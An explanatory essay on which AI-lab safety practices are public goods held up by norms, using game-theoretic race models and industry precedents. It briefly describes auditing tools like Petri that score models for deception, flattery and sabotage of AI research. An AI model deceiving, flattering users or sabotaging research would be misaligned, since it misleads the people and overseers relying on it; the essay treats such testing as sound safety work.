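# Safety practices that AI labs keep up by norm, and whether they survive competition

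## Which safety practices are public goods held up by norms?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also test models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, share research on keeping models under control, let outsiders examine their systems, and promise to hold a model back if its safeguards fall short. Customers pay for only some of this safety work, and for years the law required very little of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) says that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed regulation on the most advanced models as of July 2025. Labs have done much of this work because they, their staff and their critics expect a responsible lab to do it. That expectation is under strain. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety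 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a later finding by the same institute that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

The testing tool Petri is an example of safety work that one lab paid for and others benefit from. Anthropic released it in October 2025 as open-source software, which anyone may download and adapt. One AI model, the auditor, engages the model under test in a simulated scenario. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behavior such as deception, flattery of the user or help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first trials covered 14 leading models, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made Petri a major part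 of how it checks whether a model would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's January 2026 update, *Petri 2.0*, added 70 scenarios and results for newer models. Anthropic later handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would see its results as neutral.

Critics also benefit from the test results that labs pay to produce. Labs publish these results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its abilities, risks and safety tests. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's published risk report to question Anthropic's reasoning. METR pointed out that most of the tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic's low estimate of the risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

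### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. Ocean fish are open to all, but they are not a public good because they run out. Reading an academic journal doesn't use it up, but the journal isn't a public good either, since its publisher can shut out people who have not subscribed. A stable climate meets both conditions, and so does a testing tool on a public website.

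The benefit that METR or a rival lab gets from Anthropic's work is an externality, meaning an effect of a decision on people who had no part in making it. Externalities can also be harmful, as when a lab releases an unsafe model that harms outsiders. Beneficial externalities encourage free riding, which means using a public good without helping to provide it. For example, a lab can run Petri on its own models without having hired anyone to write it.

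This leads to too little safety work, as a simple example shows. Suppose publishing an evaluation costs a lab *c* and benefits the lab by *b* and everyone else by *e*. A self-interested lab publishes only when *b* is greater than *c*, but society is better off whenever *b* + *e* is greater than *c*. With invented figures of 10 for *c*, 6 for *b* and 30 for *e*, publishing leaves society as a whole 26 better off but the lab 4 worse off. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, makes the same point about AI safety in general, which is that companies bear the costs privately and cannot capture the benefits.

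### What makes a practice a norm

A law, a subsidy or a norm can close that gap. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people keep because others keep it and disapprove of those who do not. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule, know which situations it applies to, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). If they lose either belief, they no longer prefer to follow the rule. Together, the two beliefs can turn a situation in which each party would rather shirk into one in which each would rather match the others.

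Both expectations were visible in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described such cards as standard in the industry. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with what other major labs did. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, then called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". These rebukes are better evidence of a norm than quiet compliance would have been, because labs that all publish system cards might each have private reasons for doing so.

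A norm also applies only within a particular group. The Future of Life Institute cautioned that self-governance and information-sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. Chinese labs are not entirely separate from the others, though, since Barak counted DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish.

Habits, marketing choices and moral convictions can all look like norms from outside, but a practice that rests on a norm becomes less attractive when rivals abandon it. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter out of habit, to take one of Bicchieri's examples, and would go on wearing them if everyone else stopped, because they have their own reasons. A lab that tests a model to find faults before customers do is in the same position. A marketing choice also pays for itself, and it may pay better when rivals drop out. If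 safety documents win contracts, the last lab still publishing them has an advantage over the others. Someone who holds a moral rule follows it whatever others do.

A legal duty carries formal penalties, but a single practice can be partly required by law and partly kept up by norm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union, while an older, voluntary framework also covers what OpenAI does beyond those requirements.

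Bicchieri wrote about people, but a lab is a company, so its "preference" is shorthand for what its executives decide under pressure from investors, staff and customers, who may want different things. An engineer may see publication as a moral duty, while the chief executive is willing to publish only as long as competitors do.

### Three questions, six practices

Three questions help to tell which practices depend on a norm:

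1. Who benefits besides the lab?
2. Does the lab's own gain cover the cost?
3. Would the lab go on if rivals stopped and nobody objected?

A norm sustains a practice if many others benefit from it, the lab's own gain is too small to justify it, and the lab would stop without the norm. If the lab's own gain is enough to justify the practice, no norm is needed. The third condition is the hardest to assess because the situation has mostly not arisen. The evidence comes from labs that have already abandoned such practices and from what labs have written about how they would respond to rivals.

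Publishing evaluations helps rivals, officials and researchers. It also helps the lab to some extent, because a system card reassures customers. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results. This case suggests that testing is useful to the company selling the model even when the results stay private, and that publishing them depends on the norm.

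When a lab shares safety research, other labs can build the methods into their own models. The lab gains reputation, applicants and sometimes free improvements from outsiders, but it also gives competitors research it paid for. Blomquist and colleagues note that open papers and open-source code have long been the custom in the field, so it is hard to know how much labs would share otherwise.

In outside testing, people who do not work for the lab examine a model before or after its release. This gives the public a more independent verdict and the lab expertise and credibility, but it takes up the lab's staff time and risks an unwelcome finding. Expectations about outside testing are still forming. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes public outside review of the company's risk reports as an experiment, for which no established organizations or procedures exist.

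When a lab reports an incident, other labs can avoid repeating the failure. Almost all of the benefit goes to others, while the reporting lab faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Without a norm or a law, a lab would have little reason to disclose an incident unless journalists or customers were about to discover it anyway.

When a lab pays to train researchers, rivals, universities and governments can hire them too. But a fellowship also gives the lab a long time to assess possible hires, and it sometimes yields a product, such as Petri, which came out of Anthropic's program for research fellows. Labs would probably keep some program of this kind even without a norm, though perhaps a smaller one aimed more narrowly at future employees.

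A pause pledge is a lab's promise to stop training a model, or to withhold it, if the safeguards are inadequate. The pledge benefits everyone a dangerous model might harm, but the lab loses revenue and falls behind its rivals while it waits. On the third question, two labs have put conditions in writing.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, citing a "collective action problem". It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has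 strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of the industry-wide recommendations were unilateral commitments in the earlier policy. Other commitments, such as a minimum level of protection against help with chemical and biological weapons, still apply whatever competitors do.

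Promises of this kind are conditional cooperation, which means contributing to a public good as long as enough others do. They are weaker evidence than what a lab actually does, because they show what it has reserved the right to do. Anthropic also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its conditions do not cover.

Most of the six practices benefit both the lab and the public. A system card, for example, can reassure a bank that wants to buy access and also inform a critic who thinks the model should not be on sale. For such practices, the norm may affect how much a lab does more than whether it does anything. A lab that answered to no one might still publish something, but later, in less detail and with fewer unflattering results. If the norm erodes, labs may therefore publish later and disclose less well before any of them stops publishing. Nolan reported that Google and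 OpenAI both released models in 2025 before publishing the system cards for them.

### What the label covers

Blomquist and colleagues separate a core good from the tools that help provide it, rather than sorting safety work neatly into public goods and things that are merely beneficial. The core good is an outcome, such as AI systems that people can control. No country can keep that benefit to itself, and one country's safety does not use up another's. The tools include technical standards, testing frameworks and expert staff, and some of them fail one or both of these conditions. The knowledge that safety research produces often meets both, but computing power, money and skilled people do not, since a researcher cannot work for two labs at the same moment. By this standard, a published testing method is a public good, and a fellowship is a beneficial program that helps provide one.

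The study also distinguishes public goods by how contributions combine, which affects how much free riding each practice can withstand. Some goods need only one success. If a single lab discovers a reliable way to detect deception in models and publishes it, every lab can use it, including those that contributed nothing. Others, such as a shared record of incidents, build up from many contributions. In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Security against model theft comes close to this, and Google DeepMind (2025) argued that one developer's precautions lose much of their social value if the rest of the field does not adopt them. Pause pledges have the same weakness. A lab that stops contributing to such a good after its rivals do may want to save money, or may have concluded that its effort no longer protects anyone.

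The first drawback Blomquist and colleagues raise about the label "public good" is that it can spread responsibility too thin. If safety belongs to everyone, the few companies and states able to provide it may find it easier to wait. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good", shows how this could happen. When Google decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. If equally capable models with few safeguards are already available, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. That may be correct for any one release, but every lab can reason the same way about other labs' models.

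Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies will invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. They warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer presents work that makes models more capable as safety work. Safety and capabilities work are hard to separate, because a better understanding of a model's inner workings can improve both oversight and performance. Poorer countries may also object that safety rules written elsewhere slow their own development. The paper offers conceptual analysis and a research agenda, and doesn't measure how much safety work labs would do if the norms disappeared.

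### When disclosure does harm

The main objection to treating these practices as public goods is that some disclosure helps the wrong people. Attackers can follow a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards, and a training method that makes one lab's model more reliable may make a rival's more capable. Helping attackers harms the public, so it belongs under the first question and can outweigh the benefit altogether, whereas helping a rival mostly harms the lab that shares, which belongs under the second. Sharing a safety method benefits the public largely because rivals can copy it, unless the method also speeds up the development of dangerous abilities.

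Anthropic lists both trade secrets and public safety among its grounds for removing material from published risk reports. It promises to acknowledge each cut and to aim for a brief justification, though it expects many of these to be very general. Readers of the public version may well be unable to tell which reason explains a given cut. An outside reviewer with a nearly complete copy could tell, and Anthropic's policy asks such reviewers to say publicly whether they agree with the cuts. But the policy guarantees that review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that can automate AI research, or when the company's oversight trust requests it. When an ordinary system card contains less than the last one, outsiders may have no way to know whether material was left out for safety or to protect trade secrets.

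## How can competition break a norm that labs would rather keep?

A lab can sincerely want everyone to keep up a safety practice and still drop it, because its own choice depends on what its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down together is very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange. Both executives were describing conditional cooperation, and in a small model, very little can be enough to end it.

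### A norm among five labs

The model is an illustration with invented figures. Five labs each decide whether to provide a practice, such as publishing evaluations, that costs a lab *c*. Each provider gives every lab, itself included, a benefit *b*. A provider also gains standing with staff, customers and critics, worth *s* × *f*, where *f* is the share of the other four labs that also provide. Standing depends on *f* because nobody thinks less of a lab for skipping something that hardly anyone does. A lab provides if *b* + *s* × *f* is at least *c*. The benefits it receives from other labs don't affect its decision, because it gets them either way.

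With *b* = 1 and *s* = 3, a lab's choice depends on its rivals as follows.

| Other labs that provide | Gain from providing | If *c* = 3 | If *c* = 3.5 | If *c* = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | provides | provides | stops |
| 3 | 3.25 | provides | stops | stops |
| 2 | 2.5 | stops | stops | stops |
| 1 | 1.75 | stops | stops | stops |
| 0 | 1 | stops | stops | stops |

At a cost of 3, the norm survives one defector. Each of the four remaining labs sees three others still providing, and its gain of 3.25 covers the cost. After a second defection the gain drops to 2.5, the remaining three stop, and no lab has a reason to start again alone. The same five labs, with the same costs and preferences, can therefore settle at full provision or at none. Each would be better off by 5 at full provision than at none (5 in benefits plus 3 in standing, minus the cost of 3), but no lab can restore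 full provision alone.

At a cost of 3.5, one defector is enough to make the norm collapse. At 4.5, the norm fails even if every lab starts out complying, because the most a lab can gain is 4. Yet each provider's work is worth 5 to the five labs together, not counting any benefit to people outside the industry.

Suppose that a law or contract imposes a penalty of 3.5 on any lab that does not provide, whatever the others do. At a cost of 4.5, a lab then provides even if it is the only one, since 1 + 3.5 = 4.5. A penalty of 0.5 would also work while all five labs complied, but it would fail as soon as one defected. A weak penalty like this can't restore a norm that has already collapsed.

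If all five labs are alike and the cost is 3 or 3.5, none of them wants to defect first. The first defector has to be different, and an entrant with little reputation to lose is the obvious candidate. If one lab has an *s* of 1 instead of 3, it gains at most 2 from providing, so it defects even while the other four comply. The others still comply at a cost of 3, but at 3.5 its defection makes them stop too, although none of them has changed its view of the practice. The release of Grok 4 without a system card fits this pattern, since xAI was younger than the labs whose staff rebuked it, but one release can't show whether xAI cared less about its standing or was in a hurry.

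Competition can affect every part of this model. A lab loses more by spending two extra weeks on testing when a rival is about to release, which raises *c*. If customers choose on ability and price alone, *s* falls. A profitable market also attracts entrants.

### Driving labs out and squeezing those that stay

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has described two general ways that competition erodes other aims. He was defending his essay *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) against a reader who doubted that competition always pushes companies to cut corners on safety. First, some competitors drop out because they can't keep up, and spending money on anything other than winning makes that more likely. Second, those that remain put more into winning and less into everything else. In the five-lab model, the first changes which labs are in the market, and the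 second changes what the same labs do. An industry can therefore lose a norm in the first way without any company lowering its own standards.

In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Dafoe applied the same idea to technology in general. A group can ignore a new technology, but if another group gains an advantage from it, everyone else eventually has to adopt it or lose their resources to the group that did.

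Dafoe also defined competitive pressure more exactly, as how much a little more investment in winning raises a competitor's chance of winning when its rivals' investment is held fixed. There is no such pressure in a lottery, or on a company so far ahead or behind that extra effort changes nothing. The pressure can be high when competitors are level. By this definition, two labs a month apart may be under more pressure than ten labs spread over several years.

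The reader objected that buyers often pay for safety, as they do with cars. Dafoe agreed that competition will supply any safety that helps a company win, and proposed using "safety" to mean only what remains after performance is taken care of. Safety in this narrower sense corresponds to the practices that need a norm, while competition may raise standards for the rest.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

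The five-lab model adds contributions together, so each additional provider helps as much as the last. That fits a shared record of AI incidents, but not the other two kinds of public good that Blomquist and colleagues distinguish. Pause pledges are close to the first of these, a weakest-link good. If four labs withhold a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and a fifth releases one just as capable, the public has only the fifth lab's protection. The other kind needs only one success. Once there is a published test for deception in AI models, for example, a second, weaker test adds nothing. The economist Hirshleifer (1983) studied all three kinds in *From weakest-link to best-shot* and named the third "best shot".

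The level of a public good can depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, on the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good), or on the largest (a best-shot good). Hirshleifer found that people underprovide weakest-link goods much less than goods that depend on the sum, and underprovide best-shot goods more. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed the theory when players moved in turn. When players chose simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the best outcome.

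Suppose, in a variation on the five-lab model, that each lab receives a benefit of 5 if all five provide and nothing otherwise. A lab that drops out now loses 5, compared with only 1 under the summed rule. It will therefore provide at a cost of 4.5 even if standing is worth nothing, as long as it expects the other four to provide. But if one lab defects, the others' effort produces no benefit, and the value of standing (2.25 with three others providing) does not cover even a cost of 3. Weakest-link practices therefore give labs the strongest reason to comply while everyone complies, and the weakest reason once any lab stops. With a best-shot good, each lab would rather wait for another to provide it.

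### What a prize for winning adds

In the five-lab model, a lab that defects saves money but doesn't get ahead of the others. Race models add a prize for the winner. They also specify how safety trades off against speed, and their results depend heavily on that assumption.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and only its safety level affects the risk of disaster. If that level is 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as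 bad as a disaster.

Less enmity makes the outcome safer, and so does a higher *μ*, because cutting corners then gains little compared with skill. Unexpectedly, more information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the probability of disaster under Armstrong and his colleagues' formulas is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It rises to one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42 percent if each knows both. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

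This result has exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams also don't always add risk. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, having more teams makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

The information result is a problem for a norm of publishing evaluations, because rivals can learn from a system card how far behind they are. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines a related problem, in which one firm can publish a warning about a hazard and its rival may respond by pursuing the technology harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warning lowers the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points and the rival's pursuit raises it by 8. The warning then does more harm than good if the rival responds this way more than a quarter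 of the time. Under some conditions, even a small subsidy for reporting raises the risk of an accident.

A prize also weakens Hirshleifer's encouraging result about weakest links. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning, but at some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The player with the loosest restrictions therefore sets the risk for all. A stricter player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match.

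So all players end up at the same level in any equilibrium where they don't choose at random. (An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own.) Whether a given level can last depends only on the most reckless player, meaning the one that values winning most compared with avoiding catastrophe. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium.

Polborn gives an example in which the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. If strength helps moderately in the contest, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7 percent for two players. If a small advantage in strength is nearly decisive, the risk is 42 percent. With five players, the risks fall to about 4 and 32 percent, because a slight loosening is less likely to decide who wins against more rivals. In this model, the risk is highest with two players, provided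 that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Polborn's earlier paper about the number of competitors. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a greater risk of doom. The results differ because players in the earlier model can loosen restrictions without directly giving anything up, while firms in the later one have to take resources away from safety. Neither result supports a general rule about how many labs are safest.

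The 2026 paper also identifies a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, Dziuda explained that a firm that leaves the race still suffers any catastrophe the others cause, so it may as well stay in and try to win. The authors concluded that labs may therefore have a selfish reason to ask for common rules, since such rules would also relieve the pressure on them.

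### Why one lab's pledge to slow down achieves little

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines what happens when one lab slows down alone. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

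Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept the delay. The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe strikes, added up over the whole period. If the three labs acted as one, they would accept a reduction of 0.25 percent, which compensates them for waiting for their profits. A racing lab requires 8.3 percent: the same 0.25 for waiting, another 0.5 because two-thirds of the danger it creates falls on its rivals, and the remaining 7.5 to make up for its lower odds of winning the prize.

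Racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would maximize their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. A voluntary pledge to keep to that pace would not hold, because each lab would then gain by speeding up.

If one lab kept its pledge anyway, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three labs would achieve. But if the prize is small compared with the profits every surviving lab can expect, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. The Harris model gives more reason for hope, since competitors in it slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution.

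Gan's figures deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to race at that speed. The exercise therefore shows how much the prize must matter if labs race, but not whether they do. Starting from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe narrows the gap between racing and the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. But whatever the figures, a pledge fails because the lab that slows down bears the whole commercial cost while its rivals remain free to carry on.

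Gan argues that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. This doesn't contradict the earlier model by Armstrong and his colleagues, because in that model teams learned how close their rivals were but gained none of their abilities. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave a lot out. They also reach foreign rivals.

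### When restraint can last

The labs in these race models choose only once. Real labs release several models a year and can respond to each other, so a norm that fails in a single round can survive repeated rounds, provided that the labs can detect a breach quickly. In the five-lab model, the norm failed at a cost of 4.5. If the rounds repeat at that cost, a lab that complies along with everyone else comes out 3.5 ahead in each round. A lab that defected would gain 4 in that round, but nothing afterwards if the others then stopped complying for good. Complying is therefore better for any lab that values the next round at least an eighth as much as the present one. If the others needed ten rounds to notice, however, the lab would have to value each round at least 81 percent as much as the one before.

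Two months after *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which develops this idea into a full model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their capabilities, and either can pause and resume. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities stay within what that research can handle. Once they go beyond it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

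The outcome depends on how large this risk is compared with the profit from getting ahead. When the risk is low, firms race and can't sustain a safe pace together. When it is high, each firm has enough reason of its own to slow down, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what the firms expect. In one example from this middle range, if the rival never slows down, a leader that does earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing at once. Both firms would be better off keeping to a safe pace, but neither can bring that about alone. They can sustain it if each keeps to that pace as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach.

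Restraint therefore depends on how dangerous the labs believe their work to be. Labs that think the risk is small will race even if they can fully observe each other's work. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

Pacing is harder to sustain when labs are slow to detect a rival's breach. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a lab could speed up in secret and build a lasting lead. In the middle range, pacing survives only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a lab's internal work, such as METR, could shorten the delay. A lab would then have a selfish reason to admit them, since its rivals could trust its restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information raised the risk because teams could use it only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and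 Koh's model, a firm can also use it to respond to the other's breach.

Firms that can observe each other may still keep racing if they lack trust. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be of a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if it is high. At intermediate levels both outcomes are possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will learn quickly of its rival's decision has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

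Having few competitors helps a norm mainly by making defections easier to detect. Among five labs, everyone notices a missing system card. But each defection matters more in a small group. With a cost of 3.5, a norm among five labs could not survive even one defector, while the same norm among 21 labs could survive three.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm can also benefit from letting a rival deploy first and discover the problems. Competition can therefore also delay a release, although a lab that waits for this reason is free riding on its rival's deployment rather than cooperating.

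### What the evidence supports

There is little direct evidence on how labs behave when competition threatens a norm they would rather keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

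*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzes the choices of 338 individuals, rather than companies, who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

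Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent played no more safely than those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Those who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often, though this result was less robust. Conditional cooperation would produce these patterns, but the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show whether a shared disaster would have made people more careful.

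The most pessimistic results depend on a few assumptions, including that a small lead largely decides who wins. When Gan makes a lead half as decisive, racing labs cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. When a lead is instead twice as decisive, capability research rises to the 95 percent limit. If customers can easily switch to a lab that enters the market a few months later, every lab faces less pressure than in a market where the winner takes everything.

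The race models also assume that precautions only slow a company down or weaken its product. That assumption fits a pledge to withhold a finished model much better than it fits testing, which also finds faults that customers would complain about. Several results also require that labs can't respond to each other's choices, or can respond only after a long delay. Labs can see within days whether a rival has published a system card, but they may not learn for months that it has relaxed its internal safeguards or sped up its research. Practices that happen in public should therefore be easier to sustain by norm.

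Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society, and many people at the labs do care about that harm. The models hold such concerns fixed, but experiments on markets and morals test whether competition can weaken them.

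## What happened when other industries relied on norms?

Companies in other industries paid for work that also helped their rivals before AI labs did. Large American corporations published a lot of scientific research for decades and then cut back. Chemical companies adopted a safety code in 1989 that for years carried no real penalties. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies agreed to inspect one another's plants.

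### Companies that stopped publishing science

Companies such as AT&T, DuPont, IBM and Xerox once ran large research laboratories, whose inventions included the transistor and the laser. Their scientists published in academic journals although no law required it. Publishing helped the companies hire good researchers, keep up with university science and impress customers and investors, but it also gave competitors free knowledge. AI labs share safety research for a similar mix of reasons.

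*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) measured how far companies withdrew from science. It matched about 452,000 scientific articles from 1980 to 2006 with more than 4,000 publicly traded American companies that did research and held at least one patent. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s published about 19 articles a year then and about 14 a year a decade later. The number of articles in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

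Much of the overall decline came from new companies that published little or nothing, and the rest came from established companies that cut back. Competition can erode a practice in both ways, as Dafoe argued, but the figures alone don't show that it caused this decline.

A fall in publishing could mean that research had become more expensive or less valuable to companies, or that companies had grown more secretive. Arora and colleagues found that stock market investors valued a company's existing research less over time, while patents kept their value. If research had only become more expensive, existing research should have gained value, because it would be harder to replace. New inventions still drew on science as much as before. Research therefore most likely remained useful to society while companies gained less from doing it themselves.

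The evidence that secrecy was a cause is weaker, but the study could not rule it out. In 1989, for example, IBM changed its reward system so that scientists had to earn between a quarter and a half of their "points" through patents. Other possible causes include investor pressure for quick profits and the growing supply of inventions that companies could buy from universities and start-ups.

Another possibility is that rivals were making too much use of the research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) examined this in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, using data on 3,807 American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015. When a patent cited a company's scientific article, they took it as a sign that the invention had used the research. They counted citations from the company's own patents separately from citations from other companies' patents, and gave more weight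 to companies selling in the same markets.

Companies published more after their own patents had cited their research, and less after rivals' patents had. By one estimate, it took roughly two citations from a company's own patents to offset three from rivals. The researchers don't claim that rivals' use caused the cuts. For example, a promising field might attract both more research and more citations, which would hide some of the deterrent effect. They tried to correct for this with differences in research tax credits, which change how much rivals invent for reasons unrelated to a field's promise. The estimated deterrent effect then nearly doubled. But the study is based on article counts, so it can't be used to tell whether a company did less research or did the same amount and kept it private.

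If AI labs behave similarly, they will be most reluctant to share safety research that rivals can build into a competing product. They have less to lose by sharing a testing tool such as Petri, although using it may improve a rival's model.

### A safety code without penalties

The chemical industry created its code of conduct, Responsible Care, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered from its competitors' accidents.

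The industry's American trade association made the code a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the program's first decade.

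King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They had unusually good data because American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the government. For 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what was typical for its size and industry.

Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as expected if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But so were companies that polluted more than their peers. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After the program began, non-members sped up their annual reductions in emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. Membership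 may also have shielded polluters from some scrutiny.

The study is stronger evidence that the code failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed that improvement. Few companies joined or left after 1990, and those that did showed no significant change in their rate of improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Even without penalties, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade.

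A later study did more to account for companies choosing whether to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program.

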